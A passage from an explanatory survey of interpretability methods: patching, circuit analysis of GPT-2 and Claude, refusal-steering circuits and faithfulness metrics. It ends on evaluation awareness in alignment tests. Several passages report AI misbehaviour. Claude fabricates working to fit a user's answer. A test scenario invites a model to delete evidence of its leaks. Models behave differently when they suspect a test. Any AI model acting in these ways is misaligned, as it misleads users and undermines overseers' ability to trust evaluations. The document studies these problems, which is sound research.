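where m is the logit difference. The researcher repeats this for every head and token and looks for large effects. One advantage over adding a steering vector is that the new activation is one the model computed itself on a real sentence, so nobody has to choose a strength.

She can also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into the clean run. The two directions can give different results. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name by itself. Putting a clean activation from one of them into the corrupted run restores the right name, so that head looks important. Corrupting the same head in the clean run doesn't change the output, because the other head still supplies the name.

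The choice of corrupted sentence also matters. In the example, both sentences repeat a name, so a head that only detects repeated names behaves the same way in both, and patching it has no effect. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names in their corrupted sentences, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, patching can reveal such a head.

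### The indirect-object circuit of 2022

Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence became a standard example of circuit analysis. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour backwards from the output, using a variant of patching that changes only what an attention head sends along chosen paths. This let them separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later heads. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

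First, duplicate token heads at the second "John" read from the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then read from the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, which changes how much those heads read from each name but not what they copy from it. Suppose a name mover gives "Mary" and "John" equal scores of 2, so it reads half from each. If a full reading of "Mary" adds 4 to the logit difference and a full reading of "John" subtracts 4, the two cancel out. If the S-inhibition heads then lower John's score to 0, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the name mover adds about 3 to the logit difference.

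Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. The name movers placed an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each one would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

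Two of the other classes, previous token heads and induction heads, supply information about the repeated name through a different mechanism. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they read from. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident, which reduces the training penalty when it is wrong.

The researchers did not expect the last class of heads. When they disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They call these heads backup name movers and suggest that they result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a model so that it learns to work without them. Judging the name movers only by the effect of removing them would have made them seem unimportant.

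The circuit describes only attention heads and does not break down the MLPs. The model could still do the task when any single MLP after the first was disabled, but not when all of them were disabled together. The 26 heads therefore show how information about the names moves through the sentence, but they do not fully explain how the model processes it along the way.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use it for this task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task partly because the answer is a single token, which is easy to score. The model got 79.7% of the prompts right in that study. In the 2022 data, it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but that may be an easier standard because the right name only had to be preferred to one other word.

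### Estimating effects with gradients

Patching needs a separate run for every node or edge, which is slow when there are thousands of them. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from a gradient, which lists how fast the logit difference changes as each entry of an activation increases. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the nodes together. The estimate, called attribution patching, is

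effect of u ≈ (u_clean − u_corrupted) · (gradient of m at u).

If the two activations differ by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3), the estimated effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

This assumes that the effect follows a straight line. Suppose an activation has a single entry, which is 0 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean one. Suppose also that the logit difference rises by 1 as the entry goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the true effect is 1. The gradient is 1 at the corrupted end, which gives an estimate of 4, and 0 at the clean end, which gives an estimate of 0. Averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between the two ends gives 0.2, for an estimate of 0.8. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses a method of this kind, integrated gradients, to find the circuit behind a refusal vector.

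### Graphs built from features

Attention heads and MLPs take part in many unrelated tasks, so knowing which ones are involved in a behaviour may reveal little about what they contribute to it. Anthropic's researchers have instead built graphs from features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can help predict the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one.

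Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a replacement model that is easier to interpret but imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. When they study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights at the original model's values and add error terms that exactly correct for the difference between the two models.

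With the weights fixed, each edge, meaning one feature's effect on another, is the first feature's activity multiplied by a constant. The edges that lead into a feature add up to its input. If a "Texas" feature has activity 3 and an edge constant of 0.5, and a "say a capital" feature has activity 2 and a constant of 0.4, together they contribute 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 to a feature for saying "Austin". The network of these contributions for one prompt is called an attribution graph. Removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group related ones by hand.

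*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model from 2024. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model completed it with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas, with features for Dallas promoting features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other was a memorised link, a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

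The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it produce words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

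Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published examples are success cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The software library *circuit-tracer* lets other researchers make graphs of models that already have trained transcoders, set features to chosen values and observe the effect on the output.

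Fixing the attention weights has a drawback too. The graph accounts for what the heads copy but not why they read from those tokens, so it would miss the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' studies of refusals, Claude began to answer a disguised harmful request, then refused at the start of a new sentence. When the researchers suppressed the features for a new sentence and held the attention weights fixed, Claude mostly refused straight away. When they let the weights change, it kept complying. The graph had therefore missed an important part of how Claude came to refuse.

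### How a refusal vector acts

Cheng and colleagues made steering vectors that change whether a model refuses a request, then used circuit analysis to find through which parts of the model the vectors have this effect. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, steering towards refusal on harmless requests and away from it on harmful ones.

Cheng and colleagues' version of patching runs the same text with and without steering, so it doesn't need a second sentence, and any difference between the runs comes from the vector. Earlier circuit methods mostly explained a single next token. A refusal is a whole reply, so Cheng and colleagues averaged each edge's effect over every point in the reply where the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens.

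In each model, between 8% and 11% of the edges after the steered layer reproduced 85% of the effect, as measured by the logit difference, while the remaining edges on their own reproduced almost none. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* also found that the effect was concentrated in four open-weight models, where 28% to 48% of the components before the refusal direction kept 88% to 101% of the full effect. The percentages aren't comparable, because the first study counted edges and the second counted whole heads and MLPs.

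Cheng and colleagues then blocked different routes the vector could act through. To test the QK half of attention, at each step they ran the model without steering, saved the attention weights, and imposed them on the steered model. The vector could then change what the heads copied but not where they read from. The table shows how much each restriction reduced the success rate, the share of requests on which steering had its intended effect. The ranges cover the three models and both kinds of request.

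| What the vector could not affect | Average fall (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Where the heads read from (QK) | 8.8 | 3 to 15 |
| What the heads copy (OV), including indirect effects | 64.0 | 47 to 96 |
| What the heads copy, direct effect only | 47.0 | 17 to 86 |
| The MLPs, direct effect only | 45.2 | 23 to 76 |

Holding the attention weights fixed thus reduced steering's success much less than the other restrictions did. The paper describes the loss as 8.83% of performance, but its figures are differences between success rates, measured in percentage points. With harmful requests, steering succeeded only 80% to 85% of the time without restrictions, so the loss is a somewhat larger share of the original success rate.

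The algebra of attention helps explain this. Cheng and colleagues added the vector s at every token, so each activation xⱼ became xⱼ + αs. The head's output is then

Σⱼ aⱼW(xⱼ + αs) = Σⱼ aⱼWxⱼ + αWs,

because the weights aⱼ add up to one. The last term is the same wherever the head reads from. (The model also rescales activations before each head, which changes the size of this term but not its direction.) A vector added at a single token would lack this property, since a head would have to read from that token to pick it up. The small role of QK may therefore be partly a consequence of steering every token.

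The term Ws also shows what each head does with the vector. Cheng and colleagues compared it with the stored vectors for words in the model's vocabulary. For one of Gemma's heads, the closest words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". Applying this method to the steering vector itself sometimes gave unreadable results. One of Gemma's vectors pointed towards fragments of Italian and Finnish, although several heads turned it into words about harm and refusal. The published words were selected from the top 20 for each head, so they look tidier than the full lists. In another head, the term pointed away from words about harm, so part of the vector's effect opposed the rest.

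They also compared three kinds of vector in Gemma and Llama: a difference of means, a vector trained to make the desired replies more likely, and one trained on pairs of contrasting replies. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but the smaller of any two circuits shared about 90% or more of its edges with the larger. Two random selections of a tenth of the edges would have about a tenth of their edges in common. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another vector, while random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10%.

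This bears on the problem of many vectors with the same effect. The circuits suggest that the three vectors act through the same mechanism, even though their cosines might make them seem to represent three different things. It is less clear that this mechanism is specific to refusal, because Cheng and colleagues did not test other behaviours or steer at other layers. A politeness vector added at the same layer might use many of the same edges. Comparing its circuit with these would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal.

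Cheng and colleagues used the patching results to choose which of each vector's entries to keep, and could set the rest to zero (about 85% in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama) while keeping most of the effect. Part of this is redundancy, since the vectors also still worked after about 40% of their entries were removed at random. Even so, the result supports the weaker claim about identifiability from the previous section, that two vectors can differ in most of their entries and steer almost equally well.

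### Finding circuits and steering with the same directions

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) propose in *Circuit Fingerprints* that circuit analysis and steering are two uses of one underlying geometry. They hypothesize that a model given only an answer, such as "Paris", processes it with the same parts it would use to produce that answer. If so, researchers could find a circuit without patching or gradients.

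In one method, researchers run "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately and subtract one final activation from the other to get a direction that distinguishes the two answers. Then they run two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record how the output of each head and MLP changes between them. Each head or MLP's score is the dot product of that change with the answer direction. If the direction is (1, 0) and two heads' outputs change by (2, 1) and (−0.5, 3), their scores are 2 and −0.5. The second head's output changes more, but mostly in a direction unrelated to the choice between Paris and Rome. A further calculation scores parts that affect the answer only through later parts.

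Saurez and colleagues tested the method on the indirect-object task, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions, in four models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Its circuits usually matched the full model's behaviour about as well as those from gradient methods. However, they matched it slightly less well than circuits from integrated gradients in all eleven comparisons, so the method's appeal is its simplicity and the idea behind it.

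To test the steering half of the hypothesis, they used the answer directions to change the model's choice on the indirect-object task. This turned the average logit difference negative, to −4.07, compared with −7.34 when they patched in activations from a corrupted prompt. The directions therefore reproduced much, but not all, of the effect of patching.

They also steered Llama-3.2-1B towards five emotions, using directions from instructions such as "Answer with joy". A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of steered replies, compared with 53.1% of replies when the model was only given the instruction. Steering did much better than the instruction for joy, sadness and surprise, but worse for disgust and far worse for anger (24.5% against 55.1%). Steering towards sadness or disgust also introduced some factual errors, such as a reply that gave Alexander Graham Bell's name as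 "Alexander Bonniweeper".

These results make it plausible that the same directions can both locate and steer a circuit when the answer is one known word. The evidence is weaker for traits. The comparison with gradient methods covers only tasks with short, fixed answers, and steering a model well towards joy doesn't establish that it uses the same heads when it produces joyful text without steering.

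### What a circuit explains

Researchers can use a circuit to predict when a behaviour will fail. The indirect-object circuit depends on detecting the name that occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating the other name should disrupt it. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and one in which John gives someone a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small then gave "John" a higher probability than the correct answer, "Mary", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

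A vector that made the model favour "Mary" would not have led anyone to this test, because it doesn't show what the choice normally depends on. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit. They also don't fully understand why it occurs, since the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Mary" too.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a case much closer to flattery. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved finding a cosine, which it can't calculate directly, and multiplying it by 5. The user said he had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out its steps, giving the cosine as 0.8 and multiplying it by 5 to get 4. The attribution graph showed that Claude had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and division by 5 moved its reply away from 0.8.

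A flattery vector might give a high reading on that reply, but it would not show that Claude invented the working to fit the user's answer. The graph covers only one prompt, so it can't show how often Claude does this. It does suggest a test of Claude's outputs that anyone can run on many prompts, by changing the number the user claims to have found and checking whether the cosine in Claude's reply changes with it.

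## The numbers a circuit yields and how far to trust them

To test whether the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit produce the behaviour, researchers ablate the rest of GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all the other parts with zeros, averages or activations from another sentence. They then check whether the circuit still favours the right name.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

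Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces on its own. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside models, define it as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is a score for the task, usually the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and m(nothing) is the score when researchers ablate every part of the model. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0 for the fully ablated model, and 3.4 for the circuit alone. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.4 − 0)/(4.0 − 0) = 0.85.

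The result depends on the baseline. If the replacement activations come from a sentence in which the other name is correct, ablating everything might give −4.0 instead of 0. A circuit that still reaches 3.4 would then score 7.4/8.0, or about 0.93.

The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, so a circuit can score well just by being large. Researchers therefore also ask whether a circuit is **minimal**, meaning that it contains no edges it could do without, and **complete**, meaning that it contains everything the model uses for the task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar requirement, that removing the circuit should leave the model unable to do the task.

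A circuit can't always be both complete and minimal. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name by itself, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small can when the main ones fail. A circuit with only one of these heads is faithful and minimal but incomplete, because the model can still do the task without that circuit. Adding the other head makes the circuit complete but no longer minimal, since removing either head alone makes no difference.

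### Scoring a method at every circuit size

Most methods for finding circuits rank a model's edges by their estimated effect and keep those above some threshold. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit and usually a different faithfulness score, so comparing two methods at one threshold can be unfair. Mueller and colleagues instead plot faithfulness against k, the share of the model's edges in the circuit, and compute two areas:

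CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best.

Suppose a method's circuits have faithfulness 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.0 at sizes 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and we join these points with straight segments. The areas under the three segments are 0.075, 0.225 and 0.55, so CPR is 0.85. The areas between the segments and the line at faithfulness 1 are 0.175, about 0.04 and 0.05, so CMD is about 0.27.

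If the third score were 1.0 instead of 1.2, CPR would fall to about 0.78 and CMD would improve to about 0.23. The overshoot therefore helps the method on CPR and hurts it on CMD. A circuit can overshoot when it leaves out parts of the model that reduce its preference for the right answer. For example, a circuit without GPT-2 small's negative name movers may favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. CPR suits a researcher who wants to find the parts that promote a behaviour, while CMD suits one who wants to explain everything the model does on the task, including the parts that suppress that behaviour.

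Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found an extreme overshoot when they studied how Pythia-70m, a very small model, handles sentences that are ambiguous at first. The text "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. A circuit of 65 sparse autoencoder features for such sentences had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that, relative to the baseline, its preference between the two continuations was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's. A circuit of 155 features for another kind of sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song", had a faithfulness of only 0.20.

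Hanna and Mueller think the score of 3.48 probably means that they missed many important features that push the other way. When they lowered the threshold, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, but getting close took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand. The circuit that scored 3.48 is much worse than the one that scored 0.20 if judged by distance from 1 (2.48 against 0.80), although it would add more to CPR.

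The features in these circuits still affected the model's behaviour. When Hanna and Mueller changed the ones they had labelled as detecting subjects and objects, the model's preference reversed, and the same happened on thousands of new sentences. Changing random features had little effect. A circuit with a bad faithfulness score may therefore contain parts that influence the behaviour, even though it is a poor account of the whole mechanism.

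### What the benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues compared methods on identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, using four models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also trained a model to use a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check directly whether each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. Guessing scores about 0.5.

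The table shows some of the results. Lower is better for CMD and higher is better for AUROC.

| Method | CMD, indirect objects, GPT-2 small | CMD, indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
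| Integrated gradients, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Integrated gradients with varying inputs did best on average on both CPR and CMD, though several other methods came close. All the gradient methods in the table did far better than chance. A method would get a CMD of 0.75 if its circuits reproduced nothing with half the model's edges and everything only with all of them. A random half of a model's edges therefore seems almost useless by itself.

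The result for patching every edge is surprising, because patching measures each edge's effect exactly and the gradient methods only estimate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since patching is slow. They also note that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. The two heads that can each supply the right name are a simple example of this.

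A method with a good CMD may not have found the right edges. Patching had the best CMD for GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the known circuit. On that circuit, information flow routes, a method based on the similarity between one part's output and another's input, did as well as integrated gradients with varying inputs, despite much worse CMD scores elsewhere. These comparisons involve different models, so they aren't conclusive.

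The area measures also give a lot of weight to large circuits, since half of the range covers circuits with more than half of the model's edges. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour with up to 5% of the edges and all of it from 10% upwards, its CMD would still be only about 0.08. That method would not help someone who hopes to explain a behaviour with 1% of a model.

A separate part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. If a method has found the right place, replacing the stored position with one from another question should change the model's answer to match. A method that learns directions using a hypothesis about the variable did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the individual entries of the activation. This result is a reason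 to test circuits built from features as carefully as circuits built from heads, even if the features have convincing labels.

### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

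Miller and colleagues' main example is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. In Wang and colleagues' original test, which replaced the outputs of whole heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit also specifies the connections between heads, so ablating only the connections outside it should be a better test of Wang and colleagues' claim. When Miller and colleagues did this at the tokens the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they used activations from another sentence instead of averages, or ablated at every token instead of only the specified ones. Some combinations gave scores below 0%.

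The score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit by calculating the percentages first.

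Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The full model may barely favour either name on some prompts, and dividing by a number so close to zero would explain these outliers. But the less extreme scores were spread out too. A circuit can match the model on average because overshooting on some prompts cancels out undershooting on others, much as average steerability can hide inputs that move in the wrong direction.

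Miller and colleagues argue that there is no one correct ablation, because the choice partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings were known. At each token, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are an x. One of its edges carries only information about the tokens' positions. The fifth token is in fifth place in every text, so replacing this edge's activation with its activation from another text changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. The edge seems essential if the activation is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the position information.

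This had affected an earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods replaced activations with ones from other texts, but the circuit counted as correct was the one needed when activations were replaced with zeros, so all three methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to find the circuit and to define the correct one, all three recovered it perfectly.

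In the indirect-object task, replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros also removes whatever makes the model output a name at all, so the circuit has to include it. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves that in place, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Both are reasonable to study, but we can't infer much about one from a score for the other.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

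Researchers can't tell from a faithfulness of 0.87 alone whether a circuit is good enough. Shi and colleagues devised three strict statistical tests that an ideal circuit should pass.

**Equivalence** compares the circuit with the full model prompt by prompt. If they are equivalent, each should get the higher score about half the time, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%. **Independence** tests the model with the circuit removed. If the circuit performed the whole task, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's. **Minimality** checks for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, then removed edges from those paths to measure how much a useless edge changes the score. An edge in the original circuit fails if removing it changes the score no more than removing one of these random edges does.

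They applied the tests to six circuits, two of them from compiled models. Among the others, the induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
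|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled models passed every test, which suggests that the tests are not impossibly strict. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, and the circuits that did better came from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

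Despite these failures, both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they aren't arbitrary. The equivalence test is also oddly strict, because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scores slightly too low fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest can pass.

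Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant difference or relationship, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real difference or relationship. They also found that the damage from removing a circuit does not reliably indicate its quality. When they replaced activations with those from similar sentences, ablating all of GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros.

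### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers use faithfulness both to describe circuits and to choose between them, so it matters whether the better circuit scores higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges or heads, so that neither had a size advantage.

They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the full model's, which is 0 when the two are identical. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for the greater-than task, how often it gave a valid later year. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on these new prompts.

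One experiment used circuits made by swapping parts of published circuits for parts from outside them. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, 4.4% to 7.8% of circuit pairs were misranked on four tasks in small pretrained language models. The rates were higher for circuits that automatic methods had found on the same tasks. The table shows these rates and, in brackets, how many percentage points worse the higher-scoring circuit did on average in the misranked pairs.

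| Method that found the circuits | Activations from other prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| Removing edges one at a time by patching | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Training a mask that selects edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the parts inside it, so the score partly measures how well those parts work on unfamiliar inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's own activations on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of connections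 was enough.

This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to misranking. It doesn't show that restoring activations usually helps, because the search could try up to 50 sets of connections for each pair. Geng and colleagues also warn that the restored activations may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, so they don't propose restoring activations as a new way to score circuits.

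Some of the misranking may have simpler causes. A circuit whose probabilities are closer to the full model's can still be worse at matching its answers. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of less than 0.001 but the wrong answer, while one that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.21 and the right answer. Chance probably matters too, since without zeros the average loss in misranked pairs was one or two percentage points, or one or two prompts in a hundred.

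The results with zeros as the replacement activations are harder to dismiss. In pairs of circuits that Geng and colleagues made for the greater-than task, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score 53% of the time, and it did about 26 percentage points worse on average. Tossing a coin would have picked the better circuit slightly more often than the score did. Changing the formula for faithfulness did not solve the problem either, as logit differences and probability differences gave similar rates when the replacement activations came from other prompts.

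Agreement with the full model's answers is an imperfect standard. Geng and colleagues measured it while ablating the rest of the model, so their results also come from circuits with altered inputs. Even a circuit that matches every answer may not use the model's mechanism.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

The same experiments show that many different circuits can fit one behaviour. Geng and colleagues ran each automatic method 30 times per task with different prompts. On six of ten tasks in models built to use a known circuit, integrated gradients found 30 different circuits of the same size. Their answers matched the full model's 100% of the time on average. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, 30 different circuits from the mask-training method gave a valid year 99.8% of the time on average, compared with 99.7% for the published circuit.

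Some of these circuits may differ only in edges that do nothing. If 20 edges make no difference, a researcher can keep or drop each one, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, equally faithful circuits. They would all support much the same explanation of how the model works, and requiring a minimal circuit, with no unnecessary edges, would reduce them to one.

Redundancy is a more serious problem. If either of two heads can supply the right name, there are two equally faithful minimal circuits, each with a different head as the cause. If the heads also work in different ways, the circuits give different explanations of the same behaviour. Measuring faithfulness doesn't show which circuit the model normally relies on, so a researcher would have to look at what each head contributes when nothing is ablated. Different steering vectors with the same effect pose a similar problem, although the heads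 are at least parts of the model that anyone can examine.

A published circuit is an unreliable standard for choosing among rival circuits. The docstring circuit passed Shi and colleagues' test for minimality, but it gave the same answer as the full model on only 34% of Geng and colleagues' new prompts. Three of the four automatic methods found circuits of the same size that averaged slightly better, at 34.5% to 37.2%.

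### Behaviours without a single right answer

All of these scores need a task with a defined output. A researcher must choose which answers to compare and which altered prompts to take the replacement activations from. Mueller and colleagues note that both choices help define the task. If the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random one, which is easier than producing it from the whole vocabulary.

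Hanna and Mueller ran into this problem even with single tokens. They compared a comma or a full stop with "was" for two kinds of ambiguous sentence, but had to drop a third kind because the model gave all these continuations a low probability. They wanted to compare every continuation that fits one reading with every continuation that fits the other, but this was computationally infeasible.

Flattery is much harder to define in this way. A model can flatter a poet about a weak poem in many ways, often starting with the same words as honest criticism. A researcher could compare the logits of "lovely" and "clumsy" at one point in the reply, but a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.95 on that comparison would explain only the choice of adjective. The model might use "clumsy" and still flatter the poet in the next sentence. In their study of refusal, Cheng and colleagues avoided relying on one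 token by averaging effects over a whole reply, but they had a steered and an unsteered run to compare. Without steering, a researcher has to find two prompts that differ in little except whether they call for flattery.

Longer outputs also take more computing resources to trace, especially when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. They used Llama-3.1-8B on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and an earlier method that traces circuits at every token ran out of memory on two of their four sets of questions.

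They solve this by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence, chosen because the model's prediction was uncertain there and a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed it. This reduced peak memory by 48% to 55%. A trained network then summarises the circuit for each sentence, and the method compares these summaries with the model's activations for the written text. It treats a large mismatch as a sign that the reasoning is not genuine.

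The method classified 69% to 78% of the reasoning correctly, depending on the questions, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text. Some of this advantage may come from training on labelled examples. People assigned the labels by looking for visible signs in the text, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. Agreement with these labels therefore doesn't confirm that the circuits capture how the model reached its answer, or show whether the method would catch a false explanation that looks convincing to a human reader.

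## Using steering to correct alignment tests

An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers want, often by giving it a chance to misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a scenario in which the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been leaking company techniques to students. Emails show that a compliance scan will soon find the evidence, and the model could delete it during a maintenance window without leaving a log. A model that recognises this as a test may leave the evidence alone for that reason, so its good score would be weak evidence of what it would do in a real company.

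Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. It already affects what developers report in system cards, the documents they publish about tests of a new model. In a passage Willison quotes from the Claude Haiku 4.5 card, Anthropic says it chose not to report full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in similar real situations.

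### Measuring awareness without steering

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses only a model's words to measure its awareness of being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. They also show the model two transcripts and ask which is more likely to come from a test, or load a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test.

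Researchers placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. None of the models did so. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%.

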